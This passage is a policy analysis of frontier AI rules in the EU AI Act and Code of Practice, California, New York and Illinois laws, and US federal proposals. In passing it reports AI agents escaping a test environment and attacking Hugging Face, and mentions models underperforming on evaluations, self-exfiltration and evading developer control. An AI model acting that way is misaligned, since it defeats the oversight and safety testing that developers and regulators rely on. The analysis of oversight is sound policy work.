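A smaller group of models carries "systemic risk", which the Act defines as risk that comes specifically from capabilities at or above the level of the most advanced models, could significantly affect the EU market and could spread widely. The developer of such a model must also evaluate it, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Under *Article 51* (AI Act Service Desk), a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to carry systemic risk. The July 2026 amendments to the Act did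 not change this threshold.

The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers allocate computing power long before a training run, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains, so the two weeks can start before the model exists. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 52* lets the developer argue, with the notification, that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. The argument must be based on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). For example, a developer that spent 2 × 10^25 FLOP on a disappointing model could submit test scores far below those of the leading models.

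The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* include the number of parameters and the size or quality of the training data. This power could cover a small but very capable model such as o1-mini. But the Commission or the panel has to notice the model first, and its developer has little reason to draw attention to it.

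### Companies that modify a model

Many European companies adapt someone else's model instead of training their own. The Commission treats such a company as the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's "generality, capabilities, or systemic risk", according to guidelines quoted by PYMNTS. The usual indicator, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, which almost no ordinary adaptation exceeds.

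A company that does cross this line has to document only its own changes. But if the original model had systemic risk, the company takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notification, as Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains. The one-third test applies only to anyone other than the original developer. The original developer's changes to its own model count as work on the same model, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), so its existing duties continue.

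Compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is, because removing a model's refusals makes misuse much easier but takes far less than a third of the original compute. The Commission could probably still act, since Orrick describes the one-third test as only indicative. But it would struggle to enforce the rules against an anonymous person who posts the altered model online. The original developer's decision about whether to publish the weights is the more practical safeguard.

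### From identifying risks to reporting them

The Code of Practice has three chapters, and only the safety and security chapter is specific to models with systemic risk. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) sets out ten commitments covering a developer's work from its first list of risks to its reports after release.

The developer starts by considering risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and decides which of them are systemic. It must always include four:

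- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

The chapter lists child sexual abuse material and damage to public mental health only as examples to consider, so it guarantees much less attention to everyday harms than to catastrophes.

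For each of the four risks, the developer then defines tiers based mainly on what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be beyond the model's current abilities. For cyberattacks, one tier might be helping a beginner use known methods, and the next might be breaking into a well-defended company without human help. The developer describes the safeguards each tier would need and estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. That estimate is useful for securing model weights, which can take years, although the chapter doesn't set a deadline for starting that work.

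The developer runs quick tests throughout development, at points it has chosen in advance, and a full assessment at least before release. In the full assessment, testers should try as hard as a real attacker would, guard against the model deliberately underperforming, and have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The chapter describes 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Independent outsiders must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than one already assessed or the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. A public call open for 20 business days is an example of such a search. This seems fairly easy to satisfy, but a developer that finds nobody must allow for the extra uncertainty.

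The developer uses the results to estimate how likely and how severe each harm is. The estimates may be numbers or words such as "moderate". The developer then chooses safeguards that can withstand attempts to defeat them. The chapter lists options, such as filters and limiting access to vetted users, but does not require any of them.

A signatory may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it finds the risk acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in the tests and for safeguards that fail. Otherwise it must add safeguards and assess the model again, and if necessary restrict or withdraw it. The Code makes no exception for a developer whose competitors are less careful. Anthropic dropped its own unconditional pledge in February 2026, but as a signatory it still has a similar commitment in Europe. It decides for itself what risk is acceptable.

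The developer must send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers, by the time it releases the model. It does not have to wait for the office's approval. The report explains why the developer went ahead with the release and gives the test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. In some cases the developer can send a short interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later. The developer updates the report at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions.

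Serious incidents have their own deadlines, which start when the developer learns that its model was involved:

| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights protections | 15 days |

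OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. If it also learned of their part that day, a first report would have been due by 26 July. The developer must then send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

### The security goal

Each signatory sets a "Security Goal" that names the attackers its protection must withstand. The goal must cover outside attackers who are not working for a state. The chapter describes these as roughly ten experienced professionals with major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company, who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The goal must also cover insiders, including disgruntled employees, industrial spies and the AI models themselves.

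These attackers roughly match those in RAND's SL3. The chapter doesn't require SL3 by name, but it requires developers to report how far their measures align with international standards or other guidance, and cites RAND's report as an example.

The compulsory list of threat actors does not include foreign intelligence services. A developer must add "other expected threat actors" based on what its models can do now and will soon be able to do. For a model like Astra, these should include states. The chapter leaves this judgement to the developer, which would have to pay for the extra protection.

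The listed measures include a register of every copy of the weights, strong encryption, background checks and limits on how fast data can leave. A developer can replace a measure with another that achieves the same objective. This approach combines prescribed measures with required outcomes, much as the strictest US rules for nuclear material do.

The security commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than at least one whose weights anyone can download. Developers therefore don't have to guard a model when thieves could simply download a better one. However, a single open-weight release by a company outside Europe could also end the duty for many European and American models at once. Comparing general capability seems too crude, because a model could be weaker overall than an open one and still be better at designing pathogens.

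### Risk, company size and relief

Most of the chapter's duties depend on risk. Smaller companies get some relief, mainly in paperwork and internal organisation.

| Duty | How it changes with risk | How it changes with company size |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Deeper for greater risks; lighter for a model no riskier than one already assessed | Same duty, but the AI Office may help smaller companies |
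| Misuse and control safeguards | Stricter at higher tiers | No change |
| Security of weights | Can increase in stages as the model becomes more capable | No change |
| Model Report | More detail for greater risks | Smaller companies can give less detail |
| Board oversight | Must suit the risks | A committee at a large company; one board member can be enough at a small one |

This division is sensible because a start-up with few employees can rent enough chips to train a dangerous model, and a small staff doesn't make that model less attractive to thieves. There is no separate threshold for the number of users, but developers treat it as a possible source of risk.

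### METR's reading of the chapter

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a developer's document might look like. METR notes that the Code does not prescribe the draft's tiers and that the draft's safeguards may be insufficient. The table gives three of the tiers.

| Risk | The model reaches the tier if it can | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Solve, half the time, hacking challenges that take a typical expert eight hours | SL3 before development; identity checks for advanced use, monitoring and filters before release |
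| Chemical and biological weapons | Significantly help non-experts to cause more than 100 deaths | SL3 before development; filters that survive thousands of hours of attempts to find a general way around them; no open weights |
| Automated AI research | Complete, half the time, machine-learning projects that take experts at least eight hours, or more than double researchers' speed | SL3 or higher before development; a safety case, approved by a governance board and an outside organisation, before internal use |

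Unlike most company thresholds, the hacking tier is specific enough for an outsider to test. Astra, which found and exploited software flaws nobody had reported, would almost certainly have passed it. OpenAI would then need a higher tier, because the top tier must always be one the model has not reached.

In a November 2025 revision, METR marks whether each passage derives from the Code or the Act, from a California law, or from neither. The example developer starts assessing risks when training begins. It tests again whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms) doubles, and before it gives the model to new teams, adds tools or uses it for important internal work. These checks could detect a danger months before release, but METR chose the intervals, and another signatory could choose longer ones.

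### Signing the Code or complying another way

The Act imposes the duties, and the Code is one way to meet them. Following the Code helps a developer demonstrate compliance but isn't conclusive proof. The Commission's separate guidelines on which models the Act covers aren't binding either, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* notes.

Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code of Practice. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral also signed, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign Code of Practice* reports that Meta refused. Refusing doesn't exempt Meta from the Act. Publishing a model's weights doesn't either, because the Act's exemptions for open-source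 models don't cover models with systemic risk.

A company that hasn't signed the Code can ignore its format and deadlines, but must show the AI Office from scratch that its own methods are adequate. Officials will probably still compare its submission with the Code.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models and restrict their access to the EU market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million for companies with turnover below €500 million. The Act therefore sets a lower maximum fine for mishandling a catastrophic risk than for breaking its ban on AI-generated intimate imagery, where the maximum is 7 percent (The Brussels Times, 2026, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes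 amid gender violence pushback*).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, they were titled "Simple request for information", and developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the blog TIC's en la Web, reports more than 30 recipients. The Commission distinguishes a simple request from one made by formal decision, so the title suggests that it began with the milder form, although some reports treat the requests as binding orders.

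The agent incidents soon became the main subject. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, called a meeting of the scientific panel for 9 October, and the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies more questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. Monitoring agents therefore matters more than the reporting deadline, which is of little use in such cases because it starts only when the developer becomes aware of an incident.

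Some media called this an investigation, but in November Virkkunen still described investigations as a possible next step. The Commission appears not to have announced a breach or a fine by early December.

It is also unclear whether the Act covers the incidents. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that experts therefore think the Act doesn't apply. A Commission official believes the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market. On that reading, the duties would start only after the safeguards had failed. The Commission has a simpler argument for part of the Hugging Face case, since GPT-5.6 Sol, which powered a few of the agents, was already on sale. For models that a developer only uses internally,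 the EU should amend the Act rather than rely on a disputed interpretation.

Few people are available to do this work. The evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had recommended 100 staff for the AI Office's safety unit, along with higher pay and faster hiring.

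### Is the burden too heavy?

Meta refused to sign the Code, saying it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Even a willing developer has to pay for evaluations, find outside testers and keep long reports up to date. Four weeks of testing can also be a significant delay when the nearest competitor is only a few months behind.

The burden still seems reasonable for the leading developers, which already test their models and publish safety frameworks. A few more weeks of testing would cost little compared with a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The Commission has also tried to protect companies that only adapt models. A spokesperson told The Stack that those making small changes should not be "unduly burdened" (*Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*).

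The objection is much stronger for models that are no longer near the frontier. In a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting say they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, and cite estimates that hundreds of models will exceed 10^25 FLOP within a few years. If frontier compute keeps doubling every six months, a model just over a threshold that marked the frontier four years earlier will use less than 0.5% of the leading model's compute.

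They suggest raising the threshold, adding capability tests, speeding up challenges to the presumption, or enforcing the duties only for frontier-specific risks. A higher threshold combined with the power to designate smaller models seems the best of these. Limiting enforcement to frontier-specific risks would fit the Act's definition of systemic risk, but a model that can help someone make a pathogen remains dangerous after a competitor releases a better one.

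### Should developers set their own tiers?

Critics of the industry think the Code leaves developers too much freedom. Two companies can set different tiers for the same danger and both comply. The chapter doesn't specify how many expected deaths, or what chance of losing control, would be unacceptable. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks, and all twelve did badly at specifying such limits.

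Defenders of self-set tiers can reply that regulators don't yet know enough to write good ones, and that a number fixed in 2025 might already be outdated. The Code makes self-set tiers harder to abuse than those in a purely voluntary policy, because developers have to justify them, show the AI Office the full framework and record every change with a reason. The Commission can test a model itself and fine a developer whose methods don't meet the Act's requirements.

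The critics are right about the most important risks. A developer under commercial pressure can define a tier so that its next model falls just below it, and can later redefine the tier without permission. The Commission could publish a minimum tier for each of the four compulsory risks, perhaps as concrete as METR's hacking test, and let developers add stricter ones. The drafters proposed reviewing the chapter about every two years, and the first review could include these minimum tiers.

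## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois require the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. As in the EU, developers set their own thresholds. The EU's AI Act also requires developers to reduce severe risks, while the state laws mostly require them to disclose how they handle those risks.

Before SB 53, California considered a stricter bill, SB 1047. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, and allowed the attorney general to sue those whose failure to do so led to such harm. Critics objected to the new liability, to mandatory shutdown capabilities and to a rule that cloud companies check who their customers are (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which his office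 presented as a way to protect the public while innovation continues (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53*, 2025). SB 53 follows the "trust but verify" approach of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) calls the changes a substantial overhaul. The original version covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), and would have taken effect 90 days after becoming law. Accounts from early 2026 may therefore describe rules that never applied.

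Illinois followed with SB 315. When he signed it, Governor JB Pritzker said Congress and the president should have passed similar legislation but had been unwilling to, the Daily Herald reported.

### The three laws side by side

The table follows the enacted texts in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. A "large" developer meets both the compute and the revenue tests.

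| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute test | Trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP | Same | Same |
| Revenue test | More than $500 million in the previous calendar year, including affiliates | Same | Same |
| Duties of every covered developer | Basic report on each new model; incident reports; no misleading statements about catastrophic risk; whistleblower protection | Same, but no whistleblower section | Same as California |
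| Extra duties of large developers | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish summaries of risk assessments | Same, plus registration every two years and a share of the regulator's costs | Same as California, plus yearly registration and a share of the regulator's costs |
| Catastrophic harm | One incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in property damage | Same | Same |
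| Model weights | Large developers' frameworks must cover the cybersecurity of unreleased weights | Same | Same |
| Internal use | Large developers send the state a summary of their risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose | Same, but the regulator must agree to another schedule | Same as New York |
| Incident deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred | Same as New York |
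| Compulsory audits | None | None | Every year from 2028, for large developers |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |

All three laws shorten the incident deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

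The harm counts as catastrophic only if the model causes it in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or by evading the control of its developer or user. The laws exclude risk from information that is already public in a similar form elsewhere. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

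The California and New York laws cover a developer as soon as it begins training a model on which it intends to use enough compute to qualify, rather than when it releases the model. The developer's framework must also address internal use. Both provisions would have mattered for the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

### Thresholds that developers write themselves

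None of these duties depends on what a model can do. Two companies that each have $2 billion in revenue and train a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP have the same legal duties, even if one model can help design a pathogen and the other is a weak chatbot.

SB 53 takes capability into account only through the framework, in which a large developer must describe the thresholds it uses to identify models that could cause a catastrophe and how it reduces the risk from those models. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures and only requires the developer to explain whether and how it manages catastrophic risk.

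The state can penalise a large developer for breaking the rules in its own published framework. This makes a previously voluntary policy enforceable, but it also gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague. A company that promises SL3 security for any model that crosses its biology threshold breaks the law if it falls short, while it is much harder to show that a developer has broken a promise of "appropriate" security. Even a careful company has a legal reason to keep its most ambitious commitments out of the document that the state enforces, and Anthropic already keeps its compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

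Developers can also change their own rules without anyone's approval, but they must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A company could therefore weaken a threshold, release a model the next day and publish the change four weeks later.

New York's text is slightly stricter about detail. California and Illinois require a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. New York's regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, can also adopt further reporting requirements without new legislation. The RAISE Act could therefore be stronger than its text suggests, but only if the office uses this power.

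### Small fines and narrow incident reports

For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine equals about 53 minutes of revenue. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be $300 million. Fines for several violations could add up, but it is unclear how many violations a court would count if, say, a developer ignored its own security rules for a month.

Only large developers can receive these fines. The penalty sections of all three laws leave out smaller developers, even though these developers must report incidents and avoid misleading statements. In California, however, employees can sue a developer of any size that retaliates against them for reporting a serious danger.

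New York and Illinois also prohibit a large developer from developing or running a frontier model in the state unless it has registered. To register, the developer only has to supply names, addresses, owners and contacts, and pay its share of the costs. The regulator does not judge whether the model is safe. The penalty for not registering is $1,000 a day, plus the fees owed.

The three laws define reportable incidents narrowly. Theft of model weights or loss of control counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign spy copied a company's best model, none of the laws would clearly require a report until someone was hurt, but the EU's Code of Practice sets a five-day deadline for reporting the theft itself.

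The Hugging Face attack appears not to have injured anyone, and presumably did far less than $1 billion in damage. Under SB 53, OpenAI would therefore have had to report it only if the agents had used deception to get around the company's controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could plausibly have decided either way on whether the attack met that test. SB 53 needs a wider definition of a reportable incident, because the current one doesn't clearly cover the best-known loss of control so far.

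### Auditors in Illinois and California

Illinois requires independent audits, which the other two laws do not. From 2028, every large developer must hire an auditor each year to check whether it has complied with the framework and disclosure rules. A company that becomes a large developer later has 90 days before the duty begins. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

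The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may forbid copying. The auditor's report must describe any significant departures from the rules and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state can request access to the report, but the developer may redact trade secrets and security details, so the auditor may know much more than the regulator.

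The audit mainly checks whether a developer complies with its own framework, so it is limited by the framework's weaknesses. If a developer has promised to test each model for ten days, the auditor can check whether it did, but doesn't have to decide whether ten days are enough. These audits should still be useful, because companies often fail to do what they say they do, as audits of US defence contractors showed.

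An earlier version of California's SB 53 would also have required audits from 2030, but amendments removed the requirement before the bill passed, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that help create a market for auditors but do not require developers to be audited. One of them, AB 1405, sets up a state registry with standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reported.

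SB 813 covers a more select group, called independent verification organisations. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, which gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating them. The agency must consider their technical skill and conflicts of interest, and develop procedures for suspending those that fall short. The law explicitly does not require any developer to hire one. A cautious developer still has some reason to volunteer, because a court can consider that an audit took place if someone sues over harm from an AI system, although the audit doesn't settle the case.

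A careless developer has little reason to do the same, so SB 813 alone won't lead to much verification. It may be more useful to Illinois, which needs competent auditors from the day its audit requirement takes effect. But California could publish its criteria as late as that day, too late to help select auditors for the first round of audits.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base coverage on a company's spending, partly because training compute is getting harder to define. Developers once used about 1 percent of a model's training compute on the stages after the initial training, and by 2025 observers put this share at 10 to 20 percent. In another example they give, a company uses a model above the threshold to discover a more efficient design, then trains a successor below the threshold. A compute rule has to specify whether the successor is covered.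 States could decide this differently, which would give companies a reason to plan their training around the rules.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also think much of the danger comes from what a company does rather than from one model's properties. For example, a developer has to protect its research secrets and stop insiders from sabotaging critical systems, which a rule about a single model can easily miss. US law already regulates companies as a whole in finance and insurance, where risky products change quickly. Since people still disagree about how dangerous frontier AI is, they want regulation to start by showing the government what happens inside the few companies likely to encounter the risks first. They don't claim that this should replace every rule on models or their uses.

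The three state laws adopt only part of this idea. They apply a revenue test to the company, but only after it has met the compute test, and the framework has to cover only models above 10^26 FLOP. A small but very capable model from a large developer can therefore fall outside the framework.

The table compares the state laws with a company trigger that applies above, say, $1 billion a year in AI research spending.

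| Developer and model | State laws | Spending trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Large company; dangerous model below 10^26 FLOP | Framework need not cover the model | Covered |
| Company with $2 billion in research spending and no revenue; dangerous model above 10^26 FLOP | Basic duties, no fines | Covered |
| Start-up with $20 million in research spending this year; dangerous model below 10^26 FLOP | Not covered | Not covered |
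| Start-up with $200 million in research spending and little revenue; dangerous model above 10^26 FLOP | Basic duties, no fines | Not covered |

A spending trigger works better for the first two companies but fails for both start-ups. The last case is realistic because a well-funded start-up could afford 10^26 FLOP, which costs about $56 million if a chip performs 10^15 operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. The state laws would require that start-up to publish details such as its model's release date and supported languages, but not how it protects the weights or whether it tested the model's ability to help with weapons.

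Ball and Ramakrishnan can reply that the most dangerous models will come from large companies for now, because frontier models are so expensive. That is probably true of the first model to reach a new dangerous ability, but it is much less likely to hold a few years later, when better algorithms let smaller firms reach the same ability. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53's opening findings that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need another law.

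Duties that need a permanent organisation, such as vetting staff, running a secure network and protecting whistleblowers, are better tied to the company than to the model. But a law that covers only certain companies also needs a way to cover dangerous models from other developers. A state could let its regulator designate a model after a capability test, as the European Commission can, and require the developer to secure that model whatever its revenue. A start-up that can't afford to secure the model shouldn't keep it.

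### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 has applied since January 2026, but the public still has almost no official evidence of how well it works. The state's first annual summary of incidents isn't due until 1 January 2027, along with the attorney general's first report on whistleblowers and the Department of Technology's advice on whether to change the law's definitions. Individual incident reports and the quarterly summaries on internal use are exempt from California's public records law. A low number of incidents in the first summary would be hard to interpret because the law's definition of an incident leaves out so much.

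California's attorney general appears not to have announced a penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026. This is weak evidence of compliance, because the law doesn't provide for inspections. The state reviews what developers send it and otherwise depends on employees to come forward. Large developers must give staff who deal with safety risks an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

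In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) mostly advise California on how to implement the law. They note that in the year after it passed, hypothetical risks became documented ones. California still has to decide which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks must be and how to sort incident reports by urgency. They also want the state to strengthen independent evaluation, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

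The report's description of the approach seems too generous to SB 53. It says the approach lets government bodies verify what companies claim, but the law gives California no right to enter a company, run its own tests or demand an audit. The field is also small. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and another now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Ball, who served on the report's advisory group, has moved to OpenAI. The report discloses these moves, and its call for stronger verification doesn't favour the companies.

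John Bailey compares the three laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. He argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

### Is transparency enough?

Critics of transparency laws say that publishing a plan doesn't make a model safer. ARI's complaint that no law requires adequate safety practices is accurate for these three states. A company could publish a poor framework, follow it exactly and comply with the law until a disaster happened. Verification is also weak. The GAO test showed that having safeguards doesn't mean they work.

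Supporters of starting with transparency reply that legislators know too little to write good safety standards. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call this an evidence dilemma, because a premature rule may entrench the wrong safeguards, while waiting may leave people unprotected. Published frameworks let researchers compare companies, and a developer can't quietly drop its framework when a competitor gets ahead. Supporters can also argue that transparency rules are easier to pass, since SB 1047 demanded more and never became law, while SB 53 passed and two other large states copied much of its text. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. A federal law could still override all of these state measures.

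Starting with transparency was reasonable in 2025, but states should go further after a year in which AI agents broke into real companies. Some improvements don't depend on knowing the ideal safety standard. States could require reports of any theft of model weights and any unauthorised access to an outsider's systems. They could require smaller developers to secure dangerous models, and fine those that don't. They could also let the regulator read the full audit report and send in its own testers. Illinois has already passed compulsory audits, and California could adopt them without waiting for better science.

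## Federal proposals in the United States

By early December 2026 Congress had passed no law on frontier AI safety, although members of both parties had proposed ways to test the most capable models and stop dangerous ones. The proposal that most closely resembles nuclear hazard categories and biosafety levels is *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, which began circulating on 17 November. It is a short outline rather than a bill, and it names no author, agency or member of Congress, so readers can't tell who would defend it or turn it into law.

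In 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed federal oversight of the hardware, development and deployment of frontier models, to reduce extreme biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks. The plan applied only to models more advanced than any then in existence (Sen. Reed's office, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*). In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed an evaluation programme whose results would shape permanent rules that the energy secretary would draw up (Nextgov, *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*, 2025). If the tests suggested that superintelligence was likely, the Department of Energy would also have had to propose responses, possibly including nationalisation (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier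 AI*).

### Hazard levels within six months

Under the 2026 framework, NIST, the government's standards institute, would define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards that each level requires. It would work with the Energy Department's national laboratories and with the defence, intelligence, national security and health agencies. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months, with a plan for applying them.

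These agencies know things that AI companies don't. A weapons laboratory can judge whether a model's answer would solve a hard step in building a bomb, and an intelligence agency may know which groups are looking for that answer. A common scale would also prevent a model from crossing one company's biology threshold but not another's, as can happen now.

Testing the scale against real incidents is a good idea. For instance, a scale would fail when tested against the Hugging Face attack if it didn't require monitoring during development for a model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. But the best-known incidents all involve hacking, so a scale that handles them well could still give too low a rating to a model that helps with pathogens.

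Six months is fast for a government standard, but OpenAI went from its first model rated High in cybersecurity to its first rated Critical in about seven months. The outline doesn't specify what would start the six months or how long developers would then have to comply.

The framework also doesn't specify how many levels there would be, which test results would put a model in each, or whether good safeguards could lower a model's level. Safeguards shouldn't lower the level, just as they don't lower a building's category under the Energy Department rules that the framework cites as a precedent.

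The agencies would also have to decide whether to give each model one level or three. If a model is excellent at hacking but knows little biology, a single high level would require its developer to use strict biology filters that prevent almost nothing. Three separate levels would avoid this, but security for the weights should still match the highest of them, because a thief would get all of the model's abilities.

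### Examiners and defence contractors

A team of federal examiners would work inside each company that develops the most advanced models, as supervisors already do at large banks and nuclear power plants. They would have full access to facilities and models and review safeguards while the company was still building a model. Their work would concern only national security, not content moderation or business decisions.

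The framework's main advantage over bills whose requirements start at release is early access. An examiner at OpenAI in early July could have noticed that agents with reduced safeguards were running in a supposedly sealed environment, and could have checked whether it was sealed. But the outline doesn't specify what the examiner could do next. At a large US bank, examiners report to an agency that can order changes and impose fines. The framework refers to "clear consequences" for AI developers but describes them only for AI used in defence.

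AI used in high-risk military and intelligence missions would need documented risk assessments and independent tests before deployment, as a new weapon does. Contractors would have to tell the government about known risks, the limits of their testing and significant incidents. If a company knowingly concealed a serious risk, recklessly disregarded warning signs or misrepresented its system, it could face civil liability and penalties for the resulting harm.

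This part responds to legal protections, written for traditional weapons, that can shield AI companies when their models fail. The outline doesn't name them, but the main one is probably the government contractor defence, which the Supreme Court set out in 1988. A contractor can avoid liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of dangers known to it but not to the government. The defence fits a general-purpose model badly because nobody can specify precisely what such a model will do. A contractor that hides a known danger should already lose this protection, so penalising recklessness as well would be the bigger change.

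The new liability would not cover a chatbot sold to the public, even if the same model ran both the chatbot and the military system.

### Seven proposals compared

In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three bills they consider serious: the SAFE AI Act (still a discussion draft); the MONITOR Act; and a revised version of the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). The table covers the version of the FRONTIER Act that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It also includes the American AI Security Act, a framework from Senator Maria Cantwell, and the draft Anthropic has shared with Congress.

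| Proposal | Trigger | Requirement | Verification | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard-scale framework | Hazard level set by federal agencies | Safeguards fixed for each level | Federal examiners inside companies | Liability and penalties for defence AI; otherwise unspecified |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | More than 10^26 FLOP; heavier duties for developers with more revenue and AI spending | Public reports and incident reports; safety framework for larger developers | Yearly independent audits; for the largest developers, licensed organisations judge whether safeguards are adequate | Commerce Department can suspend or restrict development over an "imminent catastrophic risk"; civil or criminal penalties |
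| American AI Security Act | Models covered by Commerce Department regulations | Give the National Security Agency (NSA) access before release and follow its recommendations | NSA review of 30 days, plus a possible 30 more | No release until the developer complies, unless the government misses its deadline |
| Cantwell's framework | Ability to cause catastrophic harm | Meet NIST standards; disclose risks and incidents | Continuous testing by government and independent experts; independent audits | Developers must meet the standards before release |
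| Anthropic's draft | Very large models, plus over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending a year | Test models, publish safety plans and report incidents | Registered outside evaluators | A federal judge can halt a model at the Commerce Department's request |
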